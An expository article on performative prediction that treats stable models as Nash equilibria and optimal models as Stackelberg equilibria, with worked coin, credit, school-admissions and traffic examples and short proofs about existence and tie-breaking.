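# Performative stability and optimality as Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

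## Predictions that change what they predict, and two kinds of equilibrium

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. When a bank's model assigns a loan applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges that applicant a high interest rate, which makes the predicted default more likely. When a navigation service reports that a side road is quick, drivers move onto it and slow it down, which helps make the report false. In both cases, the data that arrive after deployment differ from the model's training data.

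Researchers judge models in such settings by two standards. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all available models when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A model that meets one standard often fails the other.

Game theory can describe the difference between stable and optimal models by treating whoever deploys the model as one player and the people who respond to it as another. Under certain conditions, a stable model is the deployer's side of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given the other's. An optimal model is the deployer's side of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the deployer leads by committing first and foresees how people will respond.

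The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who apologizes by saying "I apologize." A forecast is usually a description, but when people act on it, it is also partly an action.

### A bank's credit model

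In the credit example, the bank is the learner, the party that chooses and deploys the model. The model's parameters θ are a list of numbers that determine how it converts an applicant's features x, such as income and payment history, into a predicted probability of default. Later the applicant either defaults (y = 1) or repays (y = 0). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how poorly the model predicts each case z = (x, y). A common choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between the predicted probability and y. If the model predicts a default probability of 0.2, the squared loss is 0.04 when the applicant repays and 0.64 when the applicant defaults.

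Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed probability distribution, which the learner's choice of parameters does not affect. The learner looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss over that distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two ways this assumption fails for the bank. First, the bank's own decisions affect defaults, because a high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which raises the chance of default. The bank could perhaps deal with this by predicting default at each given interest rate. Second, applicants who know or guess what lowers their predicted risk change their features, for instance by altering their payment patterns, and the correlations in the bank's historical records stop holding. This second problem is harder to fix.

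*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents all such responses with a single distribution map. For each model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when the learner deploys θ. In the paper's simulated credit market, each applicant prefers a low predicted risk but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of any change in features. The applicant's best move is to shift the changeable features by −εθ, where ε is larger when those features are easier to change. D(θ) is then the original distribution with those features shifted by that amount, while the applicants' actual tendency to default stays the same.

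The definition does not require the population, meaning the people or processes that produce the data, to try to game the model. Drivers who take the road that looks quickest also generate a distribution map. The map assumes that deploying the same model always yields the same distribution, regardless of what was deployed before. The learner usually does not know the map. The bank can deploy a model and observe who then applies, but this reveals D only for that model.

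### Stable and optimal models

Once the data depend on the model in use, "the expected loss of model θ" is an incomplete phrase, because it leaves open which model the population was responding to. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a decoupled risk, with a separate slot for each role:

DPR(φ, θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(φ)

Here φ is the model that shapes the data and θ is the model that the learner scores on them. The bank estimates a decoupled risk whenever it tests a candidate model on the records of customers who applied under the current one. When one model fills both roles, the result is the performative risk:

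PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ)

This is the expected loss that the learner actually bears after deploying θ. Both standards for a good model follow from these quantities:

θ is stable if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every model θ′

θ is optimal if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every model θ′

The two definitions differ only in the first argument on the right-hand side. The learner tests θ for stability by scoring every alternative θ′ on the data that θ produced, and for optimality by scoring each alternative on the data that the alternative itself would produce. An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but the definitions do not limit how much higher the stable model's risk may be.

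Retraining is the common practice of refitting a model to the data from its previous deployment and then deploying the result. If the current model is stable, the learner who retrains finds nothing better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model brings about never contradict it. Stability is therefore easy to check. The learner collects data under the current model and checks whether another model fits them better. Optimality cannot be checked this way, because data from one deployment do not generally show how well a different model would perform once it was deployed.

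### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) uses a small example to show why the order of moves can matter. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

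| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Up earns the leader more than Down whatever the follower does (1 instead of 0 against Left, 3 instead of 2 against Right), so the leader plays Up. The follower's best response is Left, and each receives 1. The pair (Up, Left) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other.

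Now suppose the leader moves first, publicly and irrevocably. If the leader commits to Up, the follower plays Left and the leader gets 1, as before. If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. A leader who foresees both replies commits to Down. The outcome (Down, Right) is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits while anticipating the follower's best response.

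The leader has doubled its payoff by making a choice that is worse than Up in either column. The whole gain comes from the follower switching to Right. It also depends on the leader's commitment, because if the leader could revise its choice after the follower had settled on Right, it would switch to Up and get 3.

The ability to commit never hurts a leader in a game of this kind. The leader can always commit to its part in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower then has no better reply than its own part in that equilibrium. If the follower has several equally good replies, game theorists generally assume that it picks the one the leader prefers. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, if the leader commits to a lottery that selects Up 49 percent of the time, the follower still strictly prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. At exactly 50 percent the follower is indifferent, and only the assumption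 about ties guarantees the leader its best possible average, 2.5.

In prediction, the learner is the leader, a lower loss means a higher payoff, and the population responds to θ with D(θ). The guarantee that a leader does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium then has the same form as the result that an optimal model's risk is no higher than a stable model's.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

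Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin, and the example is small enough to solve by hand. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The learner picks a number θ between 0 and 1 and forecasts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true chance is 1/2 + qX, where

q = μ + εθ

Here μ is the coin's bias apart from any forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Heads counts as Y = 1, tails as Y = 0, and the loss is squared error. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell the example with loans, where Y = 1 means that an applicant repays and X marks the applicant as a stronger or weaker prospect. A larger θ makes stronger prospects repay more often and weaker ones less often.

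The expected squared loss of any probability forecast has two parts: the variance of the outcome, which no forecaster can remove, and the squared gap between the true chance and the forecast. An event with chance p has variance p(1 − p). With p = 1/2 + qX this comes to 1/4 − q², because X² is always 1. The gap between chance and forecast is (q − θ)X, and its square is (q − θ)². Adding the two parts gives

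PR(θ) = (1/4 − q²) + (q − θ)² = 1/4 − 2qθ + θ²

X has dropped out, so it makes no difference how often each of its values occurs.

The stable and the optimal model both come from this expression, and they differ only in the moment at which one remembers that q depends on θ. For the stable model, the learner takes the data as given and holds q constant while searching for the best θ. The derivative −2q + 2θ is zero at θ = q, which is to say that the best forecast for fixed data is the true chance. Only afterwards does one require that q be the value that this very θ produces. That gives θ = μ + εθ, and hence

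stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)

For the optimal model, one substitutes q = μ + εθ before minimizing. The performative risk becomes 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², whose derivative is zero when (1 − 2ε)θ = μ, so that

optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

This is a minimum if ε is below 1/2, and the learner can choose it if it does not exceed 1. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that μ + ε is below 1/2, which keeps the true chance between 0 and 1. If ε is zero, the forecast has no influence and both solutions equal μ, the ordinary statistical answer.

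Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A useful third model for comparison is that of a learner who measures the coin's own bias, 0.2, and forecasts as if publication had no effect.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance when X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

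The learner in the first row soon discovers the error, because heads comes up 74 percent of the time instead of the predicted 70. Retraining changes θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25, where the forecast equals the actual probability of heads.

The optimal model has the lowest risk of all, even though its forecasts are wrong by almost seven percentage points and a learner who looked only at the resulting data would want to correct them. Compared with the stable model, its misfit adds 0.0044 to the loss, but the variance of the outcome falls by 0.0086. The variance falls because a more extreme forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low loss "steering", because the learner moves the population to data that are easier to predict instead of fitting the data better. The gain here is only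 about 2 percent of the stable model's risk. In the loan version it also coincides with a harm, since the weaker applicants' chance of repaying drops from 25 percent to 23.3 percent.

### Where the ideas came from

The worry that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it.

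In two replies published in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts that draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Both papers distinguish, in effect, between the outcome if the forecaster keeps silent and the outcome after publication. Let ŷ be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, where R(ŷ) = ŷ. Both papers show that one exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

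In one dimension, the proof is short. The outcome R(ŷ) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero at ŷ = 0 and at most zero at ŷ = 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Simon made this argument with a drawing. If you draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, the line must meet the diagonal. For several variables, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. In the coin example with X = +1, publishing a chance of ŷ makes the true chance 0.6 + 0.2ŷ, and the two are equal only at 0.75, the stable model's forecast.

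The result answered Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but left much unresolved. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers established that a correct forecast exists but did not address how a forecaster could find it efficiently. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the function R in full, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the inquiry to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

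Coming true may also not be the right goal for a forecast. Perdomo constructs a case in which a forecaster's probabilities match the true ones exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes, and no alternative in the comparison class has a higher performative risk. The stable forecast for the coin has a milder form of the same weakness, since its probabilities are exactly right but a less accurate forecast does better.

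The other strand comes from industrial economics, in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 analysis of markets with two competing firms, a book translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). In the standard version of his model, one firm sets its output first and profits by predicting how its rival will adjust. The economist Eric Maskin has remarked that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, a later concept that requires each player's plan to be a best response at every point the game could reach.

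When Perdomo and colleagues first published their framework in 2020, they connected it to game theory through strategic classification, in which people adapt their features to a classifier after an institution deploys it. They observed that the institution's Stackelberg equilibrium in this game is exactly a performatively optimal model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) contains the full pairing, in which optimal models correspond to Stackelberg equilibria and stable models to Nash equilibria.

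Terminology varies across the literature. In an appendix on Stackelberg games, Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the Nash equilibrium corresponds to performative optimality because neither side has a reason to deviate. This is defensible for the game in which the leader moves first, provided that the follower's choice is a complete plan of replies, such as "Left after Up, Right after Down". A leader who switches from Down to Up then gets Left in reply and does worse. The claim is false for the game in which both players choose at once, because a leader facing Right does better with Up. Stable models correspond to Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

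## How the two solutions become equilibria of a game

To read performative prediction as a game, one has to give the population something to choose and a reason for choosing it. Let the learner choose a model θ, and let the population choose a distribution of cases, Q. The population's options must include every distribution that some model would bring about, and they may include others. The learner wants a low expected loss,

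L(Q, θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from Q

and the population wants a high payoff, V(θ, Q). One condition connects this game to the original problem. Whatever model θ the learner deploys, D(θ) has to be the population's best response, and its only one:

V(θ, D(θ)) > V(θ, Q) for every Q other than D(θ)

When Q is the population's response to some model φ, the learner's loss is the decoupled risk, so DPR(φ, θ) = L(D(φ), θ). For the coin, the bias q determines the distribution. The learner's loss is 1/4 − 2qθ + θ², and with μ = ε = 0.2 the population's best response to θ is q = 0.2 + 0.2θ.

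### The two proofs

Suppose that learner and population choose simultaneously. The claim is that θ is stable exactly when the pair (θ, D(θ)) is a Nash equilibrium.

Start with a stable θ. By definition, DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every model θ′. Writing out both decoupled risks gives

L(D(θ), θ) ≤ L(D(θ), θ′) for every θ′

so θ is a best response to D(θ). And D(θ) is the population's best response to θ, because the game was set up that way. Each choice is a best response to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

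For the other direction, take any Nash equilibrium (θ, Q). Since Q is a best response to θ, and D(θ) is the only one, Q = D(θ). Since θ is a best response to Q, L(Q, θ) ≤ L(Q, θ′) for every θ′. Putting D(θ) in place of Q turns this into DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′), which is the definition of stability. The game therefore has no Nash equilibria besides those that come from stable models. (This assumes that each player makes a definite choice. If the learner could pick its model by lottery, the map would also have to specify how the population responds to lotteries.)

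Now let the learner move first. It knows that deploying θ will bring the reply D(θ), so the leader's problem is to

minimize L(D(θ), θ) over all θ

But L(D(θ), θ) = DPR(θ, θ) = PR(θ). The leader is minimizing the performative risk, and the solutions are exactly the optimal models.

Both proofs work without assumptions about the shape of the loss or the smoothness of D, but they don't show that an equilibrium exists. If a problem has no stable model, the first proof implies only that the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

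In the coin example, the two best responses, θ = q and q = 0.2 + 0.2θ, both hold only at the stable solution, where θ and q equal 0.25. At the leader's solution, θ = 0.333 and q = 0.267, only the population is playing a best response. If q stayed at 0.267, the learner could cut its loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789 by moving θ to 0.267.

In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) prove an equivalent proposition for a somewhat different problem. Their decision-maker minimizes an objective that does not depend on the data, subject to a constraint that does, which requires some condition to hold with at least a set probability. A "performative solution" minimizes the objective among all decisions that meet the constraint on the data the solution itself produces, so it is the counterpart of a stable model. Zhu and Han add an agent whose action determines the data, and show that the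 performative solutions are the decision-maker's actions in the Nash equilibria of the resulting game. Their proof makes the same substitution as above, but in the constraint instead of the loss. For a single forecaster, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines an "oracle game" whose Nash equilibria correspond to the stable forecasts in the same way.

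### Applicants with real payoffs

So far V is only a function with a convenient maximum. In strategic classification, it describes what people want and what they must give up to get it.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call their two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that labels every case +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then moves each case x to a new position Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). Their payoffs are

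Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: the expected value of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Here h(x) is the true label of the original case, so moving a case changes what Jury sees but not the true label. Contestant gains 2 when a case goes from rejection to acceptance. If leaving a case in place has zero cost, Contestant moves a case that f would reject to the accepted position with the lowest cost when that cost is less than 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is.

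Their motivating example is school admissions. Students from homes with many books tend to do well, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy ones that no one reads. Suppose that the students who will succeed are exactly those whose homes have more than 100 books, that each extra book costs a family 0.04, and that admission is worth 2.00 to it. If the school admits everyone with at least 101 books, every family that starts with 52 or more will get in, buying more if necessary. If the school requires 150, a family with 101 books buys another 49 for 1.96 and gets in. A family with 100 would have to spend 2.00, the full value of admission, so it buys none. The cutoff of 150 therefore admits exactly the students who will succeed, and a school that anticipates how families will respond can do no better.

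The families do less well, because everyone who starts with between 101 and 149 books has to pay for a place that the school wanted to give them anyway. The expected cost that qualified people bear to be accepted is called the social burden. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) compares many assumptions about how people respond to a decision rule. Within a broad class of these, the standard assumption that people are perfectly informed and maximize their payoffs leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden.

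The simulated credit market of Perdomo and colleagues allows a similar calculation. An applicant with original features x picks new features x′ to maximize

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε)

The first term is the benefit of a low score, where the score θ·x′ is the weighted sum of features from which the model computes the risk of default. The second term is the cost of changing features. The derivative with respect to x′ is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero at

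x′ = x − εθ

Because the cost is quadratic, this is the only maximum. If some features, such as age, cannot change, the formula applies to the others. The shift lowers the applicant's score by ε‖θ‖² and costs half that amount, so it benefits the applicant if the bank's model stays fixed. But every applicant makes the same shift, and if the model includes a constant that the bank can set freely, retraining adds ε‖θ‖² back to everyone's score. At the stable model, each predicted risk is then what it would have been if nobody had changed anything, but each applicant has still incurred a cost of ε‖θ‖²/2.

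Real payoffs can also be wrong, since they restrict which distribution maps are possible. In the school example, no home ends up with between 101 and 149 books, and many have exactly 150. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a similar general result for people who respond to an accept-or-reject rule with perfect information. If costs are continuous and grow with the distance moved, the resulting distribution is either unchanged or discontinuous.

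Actual data often look different. In a 2003 dataset of FICO credit scores, the distribution appears continuous, even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs until the state reformed grading in 2012, because teachers grading the exams raised some students' scores to reach them. Students, unlike their teachers, could not control the scores exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a "noisy response", in which each person responds optimally to a slightly distorted version of the rule. They note that in 2012 Brückner and colleagues had addressed the extreme caution of Stackelberg solutions differently, by proposing Nash equilibrium as the solution.

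A stated payoff may even contradict the behavior it is supposed to explain. Zhu and Han apply their game to attackers who reword malicious prompts to get past the filters that screen prompts to a language model. But in their formula, an attacker's payoff rises with the margin by which the filter classifies the prompt correctly, so attackers who followed it would make themselves easier to catch. The proposition about Nash equilibria still holds, because its proof does not depend on the agent's goal.

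### A payoff made to fit the map

Many distribution maps don't specify what the population wants, and some describe things that have no preferences, such as a coin. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the framework posits no specific mechanism for the shift in the data. In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) therefore qualify the game-theoretic reading, writing that one can think of optimal models as Stackelberg equilibria if one thinks of D(θ) as a best response under "some unspecified utility function".

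It is always possible to specify one. Take any measure of distance d between distributions that is zero only when the two are identical, and let

V(θ, Q) = −d(Q, D(θ))

The population's payoff is then zero at Q = D(θ) and negative everywhere else. So D(θ) is the unique best response for any map D, and both proofs apply.

For the coin, the distance can be the gap between q and 0.2 + 0.2θ. In the table below, the learner can choose only the stable or the optimal model, and the population can choose only its responses to those two. Each cell shows the learner's loss (lower is better), followed by the population's payoff.

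| | Population picks q = 0.25 | Population picks q = 0.267 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner picks θ = 0.25 | 0.1875, 0 | 0.1792, −0.017 |
| Learner picks θ = 0.333 | 0.1944, −0.017 | 0.1833, 0 |

Both players rank the four cells in the same order as the players in Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, with θ = 0.25 corresponding to Up, so commitment helps here for the same reason.

One may object that this is a game in name only. The second player's payoff only makes it do what it was going to do anyway, and anything that responds to an input, such as a thermostat, could be called a player in the same way. The invented payoff is also useless for judging welfare, because different payoffs can produce the same responses while ranking the models differently. The original payoff is zero at both the stable and the optimal solution, so it makes the population indifferent between them. If we add θ, the payoff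 of every distribution rises by the same amount for any given model, so the best response stays the same, but the population now prefers the optimal model, since its θ is larger. If we subtract θ instead, the population prefers the stable model. Data about how the population responds can't distinguish these three payoffs, and none of them reflects the harm to weaker applicants in the loan version of the coin.

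The objection is correct, but it does not affect the learner's side of the game. The learner's loss is real, and the proofs involve the population only through its response. L and D are therefore enough to determine what the learner would gain by changing its model, whether the data stay fixed or respond to the change. They are also enough to guarantee that commitment does not hurt the leader, a result that *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) studies for two-player games in general. In prediction, the guarantee holds under any population payoff that yields the map D.

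We cannot use an invented payoff to work out whether both sides would be better off under some third model, how the population would act if it planned ahead, or what would happen if circumstances changed. In the credit market, doubling the cost of changing features halves ε, and with it the applicants' shift. We cannot derive this from the distance payoff, because that payoff takes D as an input. The difference matters in practice for the learner. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt note that under the noisy-response model, a decision-maker can estimate people's costs and the amount of noise from information about individuals, and then compute an optimal rule without deploying one.

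### Tied best responses

The proofs assumed that the population has only one best response to each model. The school example violates this assumption, since a family with 100 books is indifferent between spending 2.00 on admission and staying put. Hardt and colleagues break such ties by assuming that a Contestant who is indifferent between moving and not moving does not move. Every distribution map contains a tie-breaking rule, because it assigns exactly one distribution to each model.

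When the agent has tied best responses, one direction of the first equivalence fails. If θ is stable, (θ, D(θ)) is still a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria may involve no stable model. For example, suppose an agent who sets a coin's bias is indifferent between 0.2 and 0.3, whatever the forecast, and always chooses 0.2. The only stable model is θ = 0.2. Yet θ = 0.3 together with q = 0.3 is also a Nash equilibrium, because the forecast fits the data and the agent has no reason to switch. Zhu and Han overlook this possibility. In their proof, they treat every best response by the agent as producing the same data as the one that defines their map, but this does not follow from their assumptions when there are ties.

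For the leader's problem, game theorists distinguish two ways of breaking ties. Let B(θ) be the set of the population's best responses to θ.

optimistic: minimize over θ the lowest value of L(Q, θ) for Q in B(θ)

pessimistic: minimize over θ the highest value of L(Q, θ) for Q in B(θ)

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls the resulting equilibria strong and weak. The performative risk uses whichever member of B(θ) the map selects, so the lowest achievable performative risk lies between the optimistic and the pessimistic value. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) likewise treats the two as extremes, with more realistic formulations in between. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) gives a broader definition, under which a leader's strategy belongs to a Stackelberg equilibrium if it is optimal for some tie-breaking rule. An optimal model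 always meets this definition, because the map is a tie-breaking rule.

An optimistic school sets the cutoff at 150 and makes no mistakes. A pessimistic school expects families with 100 books to buy enough to reach that cutoff. If it raises the cutoff to 151, families with 101 books must spend exactly 2.00 to reach it, and the school expects them not to, so it misjudges some families at either cutoff. This problem depends on the coincidence that 50 books cost exactly 2.00. If a book costs 0.041 instead of 0.04, a cutoff of 149 separates the two groups without error, because 48 books cost 1.968 and 49 cost 2.009.

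This is typical of finite games in which the leader can commit to a lottery. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, find that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which is a single value except in special cases such as the one just described. The leader can usually change its commitment slightly to make the follower strictly prefer the desired reply, while losing almost none of its payoff.

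The exact optimum can still be risky for the leader, because its payoff may depend on how an indifferent follower chooses. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's game, the even lottery that can earn the leader 2.5 earns only 0.5 if the follower picks Left. Bulinski and colleagues call a commitment "unstable" if another best response by the follower would leave the leader worse off, a meaning unrelated to performative stability. For randomly drawn payoffs, they prove that with probability one the leader has exactly one best commitment, which is unstable if and only if it is a lottery rather than a definite choice.

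That is mildly encouraging for learners, who usually deploy one definite model. But the theorem covers only finite games, and models and distributions usually vary continuously. When they do, it is more useful to look at the cost function. The quadratic cost in the credit market, for example, rules out ties.

### Crowds and slow responses

The population usually consists of many individuals. In their appendix on Stackelberg games, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that each follower's best choice may depend on what the other followers do, but assume "for simplicity" that all of them act as one.

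For loan applicants as modeled above, treating the population as a single player does not change the outcome. Each applicant's payoff depends only on the bank's model and that applicant's own features, so if every applicant does what is individually best, the average payoff is also as high as it can be. One player who maximizes the average would therefore choose the same distribution. This is why Hardt and colleagues can let a single Contestant choose everyone's moves.

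Suppose a navigation service tells 100 drivers about a side road. The main road always takes 60 minutes, and the side road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it. The side road is faster as long as fewer than 100 drivers use it, so in the end all 100 take it and spend 60 minutes each. This outcome is an equilibrium among the drivers, but no arrangement is worse for them as a group. A single player who minimized the average travel time would send only 50 drivers down the side road, for an average of 45 minutes.

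The first equivalence still holds in a game with one learner and many followers, provided that for each model θ the followers have exactly one equilibrium among themselves and it produces D(θ). Then θ is stable exactly when θ and the followers' choices form a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, by the same substitution as before. The leader's problem also stays the same. If the followers have several equilibria for the same model, the difficulty with ties returns, even if no individual is indifferent.

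The distribution map also assumes that the population responds in full and forgets earlier models. In practice, adjustment takes time. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a model works. They describe a version of the framework, due to Brown and colleagues, in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution:

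next Q = Tr(θ, Q)

In this setting, a stable pair is a model and a distribution where the distribution no longer changes, Q = Tr(θ, Q), and the model has the lowest loss on it. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, and it becomes one if we define the population's best response to θ as the distribution it eventually settles on. If there is exactly one such distribution for every model, and the population reaches it from any starting point, both proofs still work with this long-run response in place of D(θ). If there are several, the one the population reaches depends on its history, which therefore acts as the tie-breaking rule.

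Under the long-run reading, a learner who compares the stable and optimal models too early can pick the wrong one. Suppose that the coin's bias moves only halfway towards 0.2 + 0.2θ in each period. The learner starts from the stable solution, with a loss of 0.1875, and switches to the optimal model, θ = 0.333. After one period the bias has reached only 0.258, and the loss is 0.1889, higher than before the switch. After two periods the loss is 0.1861, and it then falls towards 0.1833.

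### Two games and one word

Kehrenberg and colleagues apply the term "Nash" to optimality, which is correct only for the sequential game, where the learner moves first and the population chooses a complete plan of replies. The distribution map D is one such plan, and together with an optimal model θ* it forms a Nash equilibrium (θ*, D) of this game. If the learner switches to θ′, the data change to D(θ′) and the loss becomes PR(θ′), which is no lower than PR(θ*). The population cannot gain by changing its plan, because D(θ*) is already its best response to θ*.

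But the stable model also belongs to a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, so the Nash condition alone does not single out the optimal model. Suppose that the population plans to produce the stable model's data no matter what the learner deploys. The learner's best choice is then the stable model, and the population cannot do better against that model by changing its plan.

Threats create many more Nash equilibria. Suppose the coin responds normally to one particular θ but falls back to a bias of 0.2, its least predictable value in this example, if the learner deploys any other model. The lowest loss the learner can get by switching is then 0.21, so any model with a performative risk of at most 0.21 can be part of a Nash equilibrium. For this coin, that includes every θ from about 0.12 to 0.54.

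These extra equilibria all rest on plans that the population would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection excludes them because it requires the population to best respond even to models that the learner never deploys. If best responses are unique, D is the only plan that meets this requirement, and the learner's best choice against D is an optimal model. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues accordingly describe the Stackelberg equilibrium of their game as equivalent to a "perfect equilibrium". In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) use "Nash" for a game among several learners, each of which takes into account how its own model changes the data. With only one learner, that definition also reduces to optimality.

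## Whether the equilibria exist and how hard they are to find

The coin has exactly one stable model, and a line of algebra finds it. Other problems are less obliging. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable model at all. The learner forecasts an outcome Y with a number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (Y − θ)², and the outcome depends on the forecast:

Y = 0 if θ ≥ 1/2

Y = 1 if θ < 1/2

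Any forecast of 1/2 or more brings about the outcome 0, which θ = 0 fits best. But a forecast of 0 brings about the outcome 1, which θ = 1 fits best, and a forecast of 1 brings about 0 again. A learner who retrains therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with a loss of 1 every time. An optimal model still exists. The performative risk is θ² for θ ≥ 1/2 and (1 − θ)² for θ < 1/2, so its minimum is 1/4, at θ = 1/2.

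As a game, this is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The learner tries to match θ to the outcome, and the population acts as if it were trying to prevent a match. Whatever the two choose, one of them would do better by choosing differently.

Matching pennies has an equilibrium if the players can randomize, and here it is enough for the population to do so. If the population's payoff is (Y − θ)², it gains from the learner's error and is indifferent between the two outcomes at θ = 1/2. When it picks one by a fair coin toss, the learner's best fit is exactly 1/2, so θ = 1/2 and the fair toss form a Nash equilibrium. The model θ = 1/2 is still not stable, because the distribution map breaks the tie there in favor of 0. In Simon's drawing, the line jumps across the diagonal at this point without touching it.

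Jumps like this arise when someone acts on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin data, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

### When a stable model must exist

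Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the set of available models is closed, bounded and convex, the loss is continuous and is convex in θ, and the distribution map is "sensitive". A map is sensitive if, for some constant L, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is always at most L times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

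These conditions are close to those of the standard existence theorem for games with continuous choices, which requires closed, bounded and convex sets of choices, continuous payoffs, and a payoff for each player that is concave in the player's own choice. The learner's convex loss is a concave payoff, as the theorem requires. For the population, continuity of D replaces the requirement that the payoff be continuous and concave, so the payoff can be any that yields D, including the invented distance payoff.

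If the loss is strictly convex, every distribution has a single best-fitting model. Because D is continuous, a small change in θ causes only a small change in D(θ) and in the model that fits it best. Retraining is therefore a continuous map from the set of models to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some model unchanged. When several models can fit equally well, the proof uses Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem instead. The 2020 example satisfies every condition except the continuity of D.

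Perdomo and colleagues also state that optimal models always exist, but this too requires some continuity. Suppose that the outcome is 0 if θ is greater than 0.4, and 1 otherwise. The loss falls toward 0.16 as θ approaches 0.4 from above, but at exactly 0.4 the outcome is 1 and the loss is 0.36. No model is best, because there is no smallest number above 0.4. If the performative risk is continuous and the set of models is closed and bounded, an optimal model exists whether or not the loss is convex.

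### Finding a stable model

Brouwer's theorem doesn't tell the learner where the stable model is. How hard it is to find depends on the strength of the population's response relative to the shape of the loss. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upward in θ, and β how fast its slope changes when the data change. The relevant quantity is

ρ = Lβ/γ

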